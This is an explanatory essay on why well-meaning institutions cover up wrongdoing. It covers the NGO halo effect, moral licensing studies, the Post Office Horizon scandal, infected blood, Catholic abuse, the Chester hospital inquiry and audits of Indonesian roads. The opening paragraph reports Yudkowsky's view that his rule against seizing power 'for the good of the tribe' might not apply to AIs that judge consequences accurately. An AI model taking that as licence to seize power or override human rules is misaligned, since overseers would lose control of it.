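The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that humans may have evolved to believe sincerely that they are morally better than the people in power, and then to abuse power once they have it, without having planned to. If so, feeling that it is right to seize power is poor evidence that it is right. Yudkowsky therefore recommends the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He adds that people who are warned only about what *seems* beneficial will reply that, in their case, it really is.

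The evolutionary story is speculative, but the argument depends only on the bias and its direction, wherever the bias comes from. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who exaggerate the harm they do to others so much that they would refuse to breathe for fear of using somebody else's oxygen. They would need the opposite rule. For the same reason, he would not apply the original rule to a society of AIs that judged consequences accurately.

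A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can accept most of this. The argument for the rule is that people who follow it get better results, and Yudkowsky calls it "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up". But a consequentialist can object that the rule is too blunt. It leaves 80 guilty people free, and a detective who learned how often he was wrong could allow for his mistakes. He would stop planting evidence, but he might still break into a house where he believed a kidnapped child was hidden. If he was wrong, he would find out at once, and the damage would be a broken door and a frightened household.

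This reply assumes that the detective can recognise a real exception, but a biased person may think every case is like the kidnapped child. The reply is more convincing when somebody else decides what counts as an exception. For example, a legislature can allow police to enter a house without a warrant to save a life, and set the limits of that power before anyone has a particular suspect in mind. Yudkowsky accepts that people can't avoid such trade-offs altogether, since every legal system must risk jailing the innocent in order to jail the guilty.

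### The NGO halo effect

Isabel de Bruin Cardoso, a researcher at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, used to advise charities and the United Nations on preventing sexual harassment and abuse. She writes in *The NGO Halo effect* that these organisations typically had safeguarding procedures, but that these did not always work. She wondered whether people who thought of their organisation as good also assumed that everyone in it would behave well.

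De Bruin Cardoso (2025) argues that staff and volunteers at non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which include most charities, can glorify their organisation's mission, values or people. Each kind of glorification, she argues, can blind them to wrongdoing in a different way. She calls this the NGO halo effect.

| What people glorify | How it leads to wrongdoing | What might happen at Leila's charity |
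|---|---|---|
| **Mission** | Moral justification: the end seems to justify the means | Her manager exaggerates the number of meals so that donors keep giving |
| **Values** | Moral superiority: the organisation's own standards seem to outrank the law | The charity ignores food-safety rules because it thinks inspectors don't care about hunger |
| **People** | Moral naivety: colleagues seem too good to need checking | Nobody asks for a new volunteer's references |

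De Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues (2024), in *How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs*, looked for these attitudes in interviews with 34 charity workers and volunteers, who described 151 cases of unethical behaviour. Some of them called their colleagues "heroes" or "angels". The researchers linked 45 per cent of the cases to moral naivety, 25 per cent to moral superiority and 22 per cent to moral justification. People most often used the mission to justify falsifying reports, usually to donors. Interviewees mentioned corrupt recruitment, such as favouritism, more often than any other behaviour, in 47 per cent of the interviews.

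The theory fits 92 per cent of cases, but it may fit them too easily. Nepotism also occurs in companies and ministries, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether the halo makes charities any worse. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show it was the main cause. Some of what the theory describes may also not be wrong. De Bruin Cardoso's own example of an organisation that puts its values above the law is Women on Waves, which offers abortion services in countries where abortion is illegal, and its supporters would say it is right to do so.

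De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein later developed a questionnaire to measure how far people idealise their NGO (*How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, 2025). They found that a stronger halo went with more unethical behaviour. This is better evidence than the interviews, because it does not depend on the researchers' interpretation of each case. But the unethical behaviour could instead strengthen the halo, if people who have done wrong for a charity comfort themselves by thinking about how much good it does.

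### Oxfam in Haiti

The 2010 Haiti earthquake killed more than 200,000 people and left over 1.5 million homeless. Oxfam GB, a large British charity, sent staff to deliver aid. According to ITV News' *Oxfam 'mismanaged' sexual abuse claims in wake of Haiti earthquake* (2019), senior aid workers there, including the country director, paid for sex. Oxfam also faced allegations that children as young as 12 or 13 were victims of sexual misconduct.

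Paying for sex did nothing to help Haiti recover, so this was not noble-cause corruption. The good cause is more relevant to how the rest of Oxfam responded. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry in 2018 and reported in June 2019. It found that Oxfam had not adequately followed up whether victims were minors, and had not reported the allegations of child abuse. Oxfam also appeared to have treated senior staff more leniently than junior staff. It had been less frank with donors and the Commission than it should have been, sometimes, the inquiry thought, because it wanted to protect its reputation and its relationships with donors.

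The Commission found that the problems went well beyond Haiti. Between 2015 and 2017, Oxfam spent too little on safeguarding (protecting people from abuse) for a global charity. By 2017 it still had not delivered the extra resources it had promised. Managers also vetted recruits and checked their references poorly, which contributed to what the Commission called a "culture of tolerance of poor behaviour".

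Much of this fits the halo effect. Poor vetting and leniency towards senior colleagues look like moral naivety, and an executive who believed that donations saved lives could tell himself that a frank report would cost lives. But the Commission was not testing this theory, and a bank might also protect its reputation and go easy on its senior staff. Oxfam's safeguarding budget may have a simpler explanation, since money that a charity spends on checking its staff is money it can't spend on food or shelter. (A later section discusses why other respected institutions concealed harm.)

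Oxfam also provides some evidence for the protective hypothesis. Its own safeguarding staff had warned that its efforts to keep people safe were inadequate, and whistle-blowers took their concerns to the Commission. They may well have cared about the mission as much as the executives did. Helen Stephenson, the Commission's chief executive, accepted that Oxfam's leaders may have meant well, but said that good intentions have "limited value" without resources, sound procedures and a culture that puts safety first.

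### Does doing good make people behave worse?

One of Ruth's colleagues thought he had earned the builders' money by working through Christmas. His excuse suggests what psychologists call moral licensing, in which people who have done something good become more willing to do something bad. If the effect is real and common, it could be a serious problem for an organisation that does good all day.

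The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni tested this in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* by hiring more than 3,000 online workers for a short job. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. They had to transcribe text from images and received part of their pay in advance, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. They could cheat by keeping the advance without finishing the job, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable.

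Some of the workers read that their employer would give money to UNICEF's education programmes. These workers were 20 per cent more likely to cheat, and 30 per cent more likely when the message said the gift was on their behalf. In the published version of the study, which covers just over 1,500 workers, the overall increase is 24 per cent. These increases are relative, so if 25 workers in 100 would have cheated anyway, a 24 per cent increase would raise the number to 31.

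Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, point out that the effect in List and Momeni's working paper was statistically significant only when the message said that the employer was giving "on behalf of all workers". This is a weakness because few real companies describe their donations this way.

Burbano and Chiles then ran their own experiment, hiring 697 online workers to make five market-research calls each for a company that sold glasses. The researchers secretly owned all the phone numbers and let every call go to voicemail, so they could count the messages each worker had really left. Some workers read that the company gave a pair of glasses to a poor child for every pair it sold, while the others read that customers got a second pair free.

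More than 60 per cent of the workers lied about at least one call or result. Those who thought they were working for the generous company falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, on average. Signing a promise to be honest reduced false reports by a similar amount, 0.54. Neither made workers less likely to claim bonuses for interviews that had never happened. The main result is not very secure, because the difference between the two companies fell just short of statistical significance in a simple comparison, though it became clearer when the researchers allowed for other differences between the workers.

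These experiments may be compatible. List and Momeni's wording gave workers credit for the donation, so they could feel they had already done their share. In Burbano and Chiles's experiment, the credit went to the company, and its workers had not yet done a good deed of their own. Workers who said they volunteered for charities did misreport more, as moral licensing would predict. However, people who lie about phone calls may also lie about volunteering.

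### What is left of moral licensing

The general evidence for moral licensing has become much weaker over the past decade. In a well-known 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave people a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements. These people were then more likely than others to discriminate in an imaginary hiring decision. Many similar experiments followed, on topics such as buying green products and giving to charity. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 results and found a modest average effect.

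But researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that shows an effect than one that doesn't, so the average published effect tends to be too large. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, corrected for this with two methods, one of which left a small effect and the other none. They also note that the Many Labs 3 project, which repeated Monin and Miller's experiment with 3,134 people, found an effect much smaller than the original.

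Researchers usually report these effects as the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column below expresses this difference as the chance that a randomly chosen person who has just done a good deed behaves worse than a randomly chosen person who has not. If good deeds made no difference, that chance would be 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Effect | Chance of behaving worse |
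|---|---|---|
| **Monin and Miller's experiment, as originally reported** | 0.87 | 73% |
| **Blanken and colleagues' average** | 0.31 | 59% |
| **Many Labs 3** | 0.15 | 54% |
| **Kuper and Bott's corrected averages** | 0.18 or −0.05 | 55% or 49% |

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, drew studies at random from the literature and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the original results but only 8 per cent of the repeated ones. Another 20 per cent of the repeated results showed the opposite effect, moral consistency, in which people who have done one good thing are more likely to do another. The rest showed no clear effect.

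All these repetitions took place online, which may matter. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) combined 115 experiments and corrected for unpublished results. They found a fairly large effect of 0.51 when other people were watching, and practically none when nobody was. They conclude that licensing is mainly about reputation. Someone whom others have seen doing good can perhaps look a little worse afterwards without much harm to their reputation.

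If Rotella and colleagues are right, privately feeling virtuous doesn't generally make charity workers less honest. The danger is greater for someone whose colleagues already regard her as exceptionally good, because she can rely on that reputation and they are less likely to suspect her.

### Who comes to work for a good cause?

A mission can also affect who applies for a job, as Schneider's cycle of attraction and selection would predict. Chicago Booth describes an experiment in which Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry company and hired 170 people in 12 American cities. Telling enquirers that the work would help underprivileged children raised the number interested in the job by 26 per cent, while offering $15 an hour instead of $11 raised it by 33 per cent. The people who took the job after reading about the children also worked faster and for longer hours.

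Hard work and honesty are different, but they may go together in people who care about more than money. The Danish students who wanted government jobs cheated less partly because they cared less about pay. A charity that offers modest salaries and meaningful work might attract similar people. It might also attract a few who want easy access to vulnerable children, so references matter even if most applicants are unusually good.

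A mission can also backfire if staff don't believe in it. Burbano and Chiles asked about 200 American employees how they would behave in an imaginary version of the phone-call job. Those who believed the generous company was doing good were less likely to say they would lie to it. Those who doubted this were more likely to say they would lie than if the company had made no claim to generosity. Employees of a charity whose director flies first class may react the same way.

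### When wrongdoing helps the cause

In both field experiments, workers who cheated were taking advantage of their employer, so the results are some evidence about whether Leila would steal from her charity or claim for hours she had not worked. On this question, the evidence slightly favours the protective hypothesis, provided that staff believe in the mission and do not think working for it has already earned them some leeway.

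Leila's manager, by contrast, deceived outsiders for the charity's benefit, just as the detective lied in court to protect victims. Neither field experiment tested this kind of wrongdoing, which devotion to the cause can motivate. The evidence that it often does is mainly cases, interviews and a correlation, so we can't say how much more common such wrongdoing is in charities than in other organisations. But the exposure hypothesis is more convincing for this kind of wrongdoing, especially where staff can hide their mistakes and the people they might harm have little power to complain.

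Leila's charity could probably trust her with petty cash more safely than an ordinary firm could trust its staff, but it would still need someone from outside her team to count the meals.

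## Why have respected institutions concealed harm they did?

Leila's manager hid 10,000 missing meals. Some much larger and more respected institutions have hidden fatal infections, wrongful imprisonment and the sexual abuse of children, in some cases for decades. Public inquiries later obtained their emails, minutes and letters, so we can see what many people inside them knew and how they justified keeping quiet.

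### The Post Office

The Post Office is a state-owned company that provides postal, banking and benefit services across Britain. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches, often from village shops. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that a branch was short of money, the Post Office usually made the sub-postmaster pay. In England and Wales it also investigated and prosecuted suspected thefts in which it was the alleged victim.

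In late 2000, Horizon showed a shortfall of about £6,000 at Alan Bates's branch in Llandudno, north Wales. He refused to accept liability for figures he could not check, and in 2003 the Post Office ended his contract. Other sub-postmasters made up their shortfalls from savings, or signed accounts they knew to be wrong so that they could keep trading, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, and other authorities prosecuted nearly 300 more.

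Fujitsu's engineers had recorded faults in Horizon from the beginning. In 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met to discuss one that had caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches. They warned in their notes that news of it could "cause a loss of confidence in the Horizon System by branches" and could affect court cases. Post Office lawyers received an account of this fault three days before the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmistress from Surrey, but her defence did not. The jury convicted her of theft. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Afterwards one of the lawyers wrote that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

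In July 2013, independent accountants whom the Post Office had hired under pressure from members of parliament reported defects in Horizon. The Post Office dismissed them in 2015. Also in July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about faults he knew of, and that the Post Office should not rely on him again. The Post Office stopped using him, but the people he had helped to convict did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020.

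The magazine *Computer Weekly* had reported sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009, but a lawsuit by Bates and 554 others did most to expose the harm. In December 2019, the High Court judge in the case compared the Post Office's faith in Horizon to a belief that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In 2024, after a television drama about Bates had made the scandal famous, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

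Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published Volume 1 of his report in July 2025. He found that some senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people, according to their families, took their own lives because of the scandal. Williams could not establish that the scandal caused every death, but he thought it a real possibility.

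Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report covers only the sub-postmasters' suffering and compensation. By mid-November 2026 no other volume had appeared, so there were still no detailed official findings about who at the Post Office was responsible. The inquiry intends to publish the remaining volumes together, but must first let everyone it criticises respond. The police are waiting for the full report before they recommend charges, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

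Some of the old habits seem to have continued after the harm was exposed. In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office accepted that it had harmed sub-postmasters and their families, and repeated its apology. But Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, describes a slow and adversarial claims process, which he blames more on the organisation's own approach than on its lawyers. Its executives also had a bonus target for helping the inquiry to "finish in line with expectations". The *Review of the governance relevant to Post Office Limited's senior executive remuneration* records that the target required confirmation from Williams, the inquiry's chair, and his team, and that the company marked it "Achieved". Williams had given no such confirmation, and his hearings went on until December 2024.

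### Infected blood

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has provided free care since 1948. It takes blood only from unpaid volunteers, and many people believed this made British blood unusually safe.

In the early 1970s, doctors began to treat haemophilia, a condition in which blood does not clot properly, with a product called factor concentrate. Patients could inject it at home, and it prevented bleeding that could cripple or kill them. But manufacturers made it by pooling plasma from thousands of donors, and one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. If one donor in 1,000 carries a virus, a treatment made from 20 donations has about a 2 per cent chance of containing it, while a batch made from 5,000 donations has a more than 99 per cent chance. The NHS could not make enough concentrate, so it imported more from the United States, where companies paid their donors, some of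 whom were prisoners.

Patients caught hepatitis, and later HIV, from these products. Others caught the same viruses from ordinary transfusions. In total the NHS infected more than 30,000 people, about 3,000 of whom had died by 2024.

Doctors had known since the 1940s that blood could transmit hepatitis, and a 1975 television documentary had shown British viewers the American trade in plasma. In May 1983 Spence Galbraith, who ran the national centre for monitoring infectious diseases, urged the Department of Health to withdraw American blood products made since 1978 because of the risk of AIDS. The department and its expert advisers decided against it. They had a serious argument, since patients might bleed to death without these products, but the patients had no chance to weigh the two risks. Later that year ministers said there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted AIDS.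 This was narrowly true, but it misled patients about how worried the experts were.

Some doctors tested patients for HIV without telling them, then waited months or years to give them the result. At Treloar's, a school for disabled children in Hampshire with an NHS haemophilia clinic on its site, doctors used pupils for research without proper consent. Of the 122 pupils with haemophilia who attended between 1970 and 1987, about 30 were alive in 2024.

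From 1989, British governments insisted that patients had received the best treatment available in the light of medical knowledge at the time. In 1991 ministers agreed to pay people with haemophilia who had caught HIV, but only if they gave up any right to sue over hepatitis. Many of them did not yet know they had hepatitis C. Two years later, somebody in the Department of Health had a set of files destroyed. The files probably dealt with Britain's delay in screening donated blood for hepatitis C.

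Victims campaigned for a full public inquiry for decades, but governments of both main parties refused. The prime minister, Theresa May, agreed to one in 2017, when hundreds of victims were preparing to sue and a former health secretary had alleged in Parliament that there had been a criminal cover-up.

Sir Brian Langstaff, the judge who led the Infected Blood Inquiry, reported in May 2024 that the disaster was no accident, because doctors, blood services and governments had not put patients' safety first. He also found that there had been a cover-up, which he described as "more subtle, more pervasive and more chilling in its implications" than an organised plot by a handful of people. Officials wrote reassurances, ministers repeated them, and hardly anybody checked whether they were true.

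Langstaff published an additional report in July 2025 because he thought the government's compensation scheme was harming victims again. Officials had designed it with little direct involvement from the people who would use it. Among other injustices, it excluded people who caught HIV before 1982, although they caught it in the same way as the other victims.

### The Catholic Church in Australia

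Several countries have investigated child sexual abuse in the Catholic Church. Australia's Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse, which sat from 2013 to 2017, is especially useful because it could force the Church to hand over its records and because it also examined many other institutions.

The Catholic Church in Australia exists to worship God and care for souls, and runs hospitals, charities and schools that educate about one pupil in five. Gerald Ridsdale became a priest in the diocese of Ballarat, in Victoria, in 1961. By his own account, a bishop warned him early in his career about his conduct with a child. In 1975 he admitted to the next bishop, Ronald Mulkearns, that he had abused boys. Mulkearns sent him for counselling and then gave him another parish, and Ridsdale held further posts until 1988. Courts eventually convicted him of abusing more than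 70 children.

Other clergy in the diocese knew or had heard rumours, but their records are hard to interpret. The commission found that Church officials in Ballarat and Melbourne often used vague language in minutes and letters. They might write that a priest was leaving a parish because of "problems", and anyone who read the minute later could honestly say that it did not mention abuse.

Graeme Sleeman, the head of a Catholic primary school near Melbourne, complained repeatedly about his parish priest, Peter Searson. When the archdiocese did nothing, Sleeman resigned in 1986 and then struggled to find work in other Catholic schools. Searson stayed in the parish until 1997.

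When victims sued, the Church could be as combative as the Post Office. John Ellis, a former altar boy, told the Archdiocese of Sydney that a priest had abused him in the 1970s, and its own assessor believed him. When he went to court, the archdiocese's lawyers disputed that the abuse had happened. They also argued that the Church had no legal body he could sue, and in 2007 they won on that point. The commission found that the archdiocese had fought so hard partly to discourage other victims from suing.

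Ridsdale's first conviction, in 1993, made it harder to treat such cases as rumours. Survivors and newspapers kept finding evidence that bishops had known about abusers, and in November 2012 the prime minister, Julia Gillard, announced the royal commission.

Between 1980 and early 2015, the commission found, 4,444 people made claims of child sexual abuse against Catholic bodies. On average they came forward 33 years after the abuse began. About 7 per cent of the priests who worked in Australia between 1950 and 2010 were accused of abuse. In its final report of December 2017, the commission concluded that Church leaders had tried above all to avoid scandal and protect the Church's reputation. It blamed a culture that set priests above ordinary people and a structure in which bishops answered to the Vatican but to hardly anyone in their own dioceses. It thought that compulsory celibacy had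 also contributed, in combination with other risks.

### Doctors who raised concerns in Chester

Sub-postmasters and abused children were outsiders or had little power. Senior hospital doctors have much more power, but some fared little better when they raised concerns about a colleague.

In 2015 and 2016, consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England became worried about unexpected deaths and collapses in its neonatal unit, which cares for sick and premature babies. They noticed that one nurse, Lucy Letby, had often been present. Managers moved her to office work in July 2016 but did not call the police until May 2017. In the meantime she brought a grievance against the consultants, and the hospital upheld it. The chief executive then told the consultants to apologise to her, and they did. In 2023 and 2024, juries convicted her of murdering seven babies and attempting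 to murder seven others.

Lady Justice Thirlwall, who led the public inquiry into these events, reported on 15 September 2026. Pilling, Barlow and Payne (2026), in *‘Complete failure’ to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*, quote her finding that nobody seemed to understand that a suspicion of deliberate harm requires action even when colleagues are unsure. Ham (2026), in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report*, writes that the inquiry criticised the chief executive, the medical director and the nursing director for obstructing a police investigation and acting to protect the hospital's reputation. The Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024) shows that a hospital risk register in July 2016 described the concerns about the unit as "potential damage to reputation".

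The courts have rejected Letby's appeals and her convictions stand, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission is reviewing them. The Commission can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the Court of Appeal, and has not yet announced whether it will do so in her case. In July 2026 it directed London's Metropolitan Police to make enquiries about one aspect of the case, and the police opened a formal investigation on 21 August. Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* reports that this is thought to concern an email from a prosecution witness that differs from his evidence. IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reports that her lawyers asked for an urgent review on 20 November because of concerns about a prosecution expert.

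Only some of the inquiry's conclusions depend on Letby's guilt. It found that three babies might have survived if managers and doctors had acted on concerns about her (Patient Safety Learning, *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after ‘devastating’ report on Lucy Letby hospital*, 2026). If she is innocent, that finding no longer holds. The upheld grievance would also look different, and Hammond, who doubts the convictions, complains in *The Lessons of the Lucy Letby Case* that the jury never saw the report on it. But Thirlwall refused to pause her inquiry and said she would report a total failure of safeguarding whatever the review decided, as Patient Safety Learning noted at the time. This seems right, because managers who hear several senior doctors say that a nurse may be killing babies should call the police, who are much better placed than a hospital to find out whether it is true.

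### How protecting the institution came to seem right

A good reputation helps an institution such as the NHS or the Church do its work, but its leaders can come to value the reputation more than the work, as in other cases of goal displacement. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Chapter 37*, Thirlwall remarks that it is easy to lose sight of a hospital's purpose among all the mission statements, and restates it as diagnosing and treating patients, with kindness and respect, and keeping them safe.

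Concern for reputation displaces an institution's purpose more easily than concern for money does, because people can protect a reputation for unselfish reasons. Officials could fear that frightened patients would give up a treatment they needed, or that volunteers would stop giving blood. In Catholic teaching, "scandal" means conduct that leads other people into sin, so a bishop who hid a priest's crimes could believe that he was protecting souls. De Bruin Cardoso describes this kind of moral justification in charities. But public trust only helps people if the institution deserves it, and children in Ridsdale's parishes would have been safer if their parents had trusted the Church less.

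Concealment also becomes harder to end the longer it lasts. If the Post Office had admitted in 2001 that Horizon made mistakes, it would have had to correct some accounts and perhaps reopen a few dozen prosecutions. It went on to prosecute more than 40 people a year on average, so by 2013 the same admission would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions and on everyone who had vouched for the system in the meantime. Even a new executive who had done nothing wrong might have faced a much harder decision than any predecessor.

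At this stage institutions tend to turn to their lawyers. A lawyer defending a claim usually asks what the other side can prove, rather than what happened or what the institution owes the victims. In 2006, long before Misra's trial, the Post Office was fighting a case against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster from Yorkshire whose branch showed a shortfall of about £25,000. Its solicitors noted that the aim was less to recover money than to deter others from blaming Horizon. Castleton could not afford a lawyer. He lost, and the judge's order to pay about £321,000 in costs bankrupted him. The archdiocese had a similar aim in the Ellis case, and the government's 1991 settlement prevented future claims more directly. In March 2017 the managers in Chester were still taking legal advice about approaching the police, according to The Independent's *Hospital bosses ‘truly sorry’ for delay in contacting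 police over Lucy Letby*. They have since accepted that this caused delay.

Legal caution can also keep bad news from the people who are supposed to oversee an institution. In 2015 the Post Office's new chairman, Tim Parker, asked a senior barrister to review its treatment of sub-postmasters. The barrister recommended further work, including on whether Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. Parker did not show the review to the rest of the board, because the company's lawyer had advised him to keep it confidential. He later said this was a mistake.

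Sometimes an institution conceals harm without anyone hiding a document, because each person passes on a slightly milder account. A parent's complaint about a priest becomes a "problem" in the minutes, and a doctor's fear that patients are being murdered becomes a risk to the hospital unit's reputation. Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, says boards are easy to reassure because their part-time members typically give three or four days a month, often have no clinical training, and rely on the executives for information about the executives' own performance. He thinks Thirlwall should have criticised the Chester hospital's board, since NHS rules make a board ultimately responsible for the quality of care. At least one of its members challenged the plan to let Letby work under supervision, but his colleagues accepted the executives' assurances.

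People who persisted suffered for it. Sleeman's career was damaged, and the Chester consultants had to apologise to a nurse they suspected of murder. The Post Office offered to drop theft charges against some defendants if they admitted false accounting, repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire who had stolen nothing, accepted this deal to avoid prison. The company's own staff could suffer for being honest too. Susan Crichton, its chief lawyer, who had overseen the independent accountants, left in 2013. The chief executive, Paula Vennells, criticised her at the time for possibly having put "her integrity as a lawyer above the interests of the business".

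The infected blood scandal fits this part of the pattern less well. The Department of Health rejected Galbraith's warning but does not seem to have punished him for it. It had little need to, since his letter was not public and patients' trusted doctors were reassuring them. Retaliation may therefore be a sign that softer methods have failed, and an institution that has not persecuted whistle-blowers may still not be open.

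### Did particular people simply choose to do wrong?

Explaining these scandals by pressures and procedures can leave out the people involved. A simpler explanation is that identifiable people did wrong and the institutions failed to stop them. Mulkearns heard a priest confess to child abuse and then gave him a new parish. Somebody chose to have the hepatitis files destroyed. Prosecutors in England have a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the Post Office's lawyers did not need a better organisational culture to know that.

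This explanation has gained support in the NHS since Thirlwall reported. Lowden's *Thirlwall Inquiry* (2026) says she criticised the service's "no blame" culture. Safety experts had promoted the idea because staff who expect punishment for an honest error will hide it. But *Has the NHS "Just Culture" Pendulum Swung Too Far?* (2026), a commentary on the report by the law firm Bevan Brittan, suggests that some organisations are now so keen to find a fault in the system that they hesitate to hold anyone accountable. It argues that only human error should generally escape personal sanctions, and that reckless conduct and leadership failures may deserve them. An institution that wants to protect itself may even prefer to blame the system, because then nobody has to resign.

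Some people in the same position behaved differently, although they faced the pressures that supposedly explain everyone else's silence. Clarke gave the Post Office advice it did not want, Galbraith asked for the withdrawal of products that his superiors wanted to keep, and Sleeman gave up his job. A single decision could sometimes have changed a great deal. If the lawyers had sent Misra's defence the account of the 2010 fault, the jury might have acquitted her, and the Post Office would have found it hard to withhold the same evidence from other defendants.

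Still, a few bad people can't explain how long the concealment lasted. The Post Office defended Horizon for about twenty years under several chief executives. Labour and Conservative ministers repeated the same line about infected blood, and the Australian claims concerned more than 90 Catholic bodies, most of which Mulkearns had nothing to do with. When conduct stays the same under different people, something besides their individual characters probably contributes to it. Newcomers may inherit the official story as Ruth inherited phone approvals. Leaders may also choose successors who resemble them, in which case what looks like the effect of a structure would be the effect of similar people.

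The managers in Chester offer a third account, in which nobody chose to do wrong. In the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript of Legal representatives of Core Participants Opening Statements 13 September 2024* (2024), their lawyer says that they commissioned reviews in good faith to uncover the truth, and believed they needed evidence of wrongdoing before they went to the police. They apologised for the delay. Thirlwall was much less charitable, but people can sincerely look for the truth while looking first in the places where finding it would do the least damage.

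The individual and institutional explanations can therefore both be true. The institutions made silence easy and respectable, and people chose it, some in ignorance and others despite having the evidence. Courts may eventually decide which people acted in ignorance in the two most recent cases. Besides the investigation into the Post Office, police are considering whether three former senior managers at the Chester hospital committed gross negligence manslaughter, and whether the hospital committed corporate manslaughter.

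### What scandals cannot show

The cases above prove that respected institutions can conceal serious harm, but they can't show how often this happens, because governments set up inquiries when an institution has already failed. Thirlwall's report on the hospital in Chester could have been identical whether one hospital in 1,000 behaved that way or one in five.

It is also hard to learn the causes of concealment from failures alone. Imagine 200 hospitals, most of which guard their reputations closely.

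| | Number of hospitals | Number that conceal serious harm | Share that conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guard their reputation closely** | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| **Do not** | 20 | 1 | 5% |

Someone who studied only the ten scandals would find that nine of the hospitals had been anxious about their reputation, and would probably blame that anxiety, even though it makes no difference in this example. To discover this, a researcher would need to study the other 190 hospitals, which no inquiry has the time or legal power to do. The documents in the real cases are better evidence than a correlation alone, because in them people give reputation as their reason. But they do not show how many managers felt the same anxiety and called the police anyway.

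Even the Australian commission, which looked well beyond the Catholic Church, could not rank institutions by risk. About 59 per cent of the survivors who spoke to it in private sessions described abuse in religious institutions, and about 33 per cent described abuse in government-run ones. But survivors chose whether to come forward, and nobody knows how many children passed through each kind of institution. The figure of 7 per cent of priests is more informative because it is a share of a known total. A study by John Jay College in New York found allegations against about 4 per cent of American priests who served between 1950 and 2002. Neither figure shows that priests were more dangerous than teachers or sports coaches, for whom there is no comparable count.

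Inquiries probably also miss institutions that behaved well. In the late 1980s a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, began telling patients and families when its mistakes had harmed them, even when they would never have found out, and helping them claim compensation. Its doctors described the policy in a medical journal in 1999, but few people outside medicine have heard of it.

We are just as likely to make the opposite error and underestimate how often institutions conceal harm, because successful concealment leaves no scandal to study. Bates campaigned for 16 years after losing his branch before a judge confirmed that Horizon was unreliable. He needed 554 other claimants to join the case and an outside investor to pay for it. If he had given up, as most people would have, the Post Office might still be respected, and its prosecutions might still be seen as occasional, necessary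 action against dishonest sub-postmasters.

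## Which safeguards have reduced corruption?

Inquiries into scandals usually recommend safeguards such as stricter audits or an independent watchdog, but they have no way to test them. A fair test compares places that have the safeguard with similar places that do not, and the surest way to make the two groups similar is to assign the safeguard by lottery. Researchers have tested audits this way in the field, and have tested moving officials between posts mostly in the laboratory. For most other safeguards, the only evidence is the history of places that tried them.

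### Digging up roads in Indonesia

In 2003, hundreds of villages on the Indonesian island of Java were about to surface their dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. The government gave a typical village about $8,800 for this, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team in each village bought the materials and hired the workers. A dishonest team could claim money for rocks that never arrived, or wages for neighbours who had worked for nothing.

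Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, measured the theft in 608 of these villages by comparing what each road had cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, and they asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost when nothing is stolen.

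A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Olken chose some areas at random and told their villages, before work began, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. In these villages 19.2 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 27.7 per cent in the others. The difference for the road alone fell just short of statistical significance, but it was clearer when he included culverts and retaining walls. An audit cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by about $468.

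Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went unaccounted for. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and the auditors hardly ever had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Village heads probably had more to fear from voters than from prosecution. Olken estimated that an audit reduced the missing share to about 6 per cent where the head faced an election within two years.

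The audits may have shifted some of the corruption into hiring. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road if their village expected an audit. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, though the teams may have hired relatives because they could trust them to work hard.

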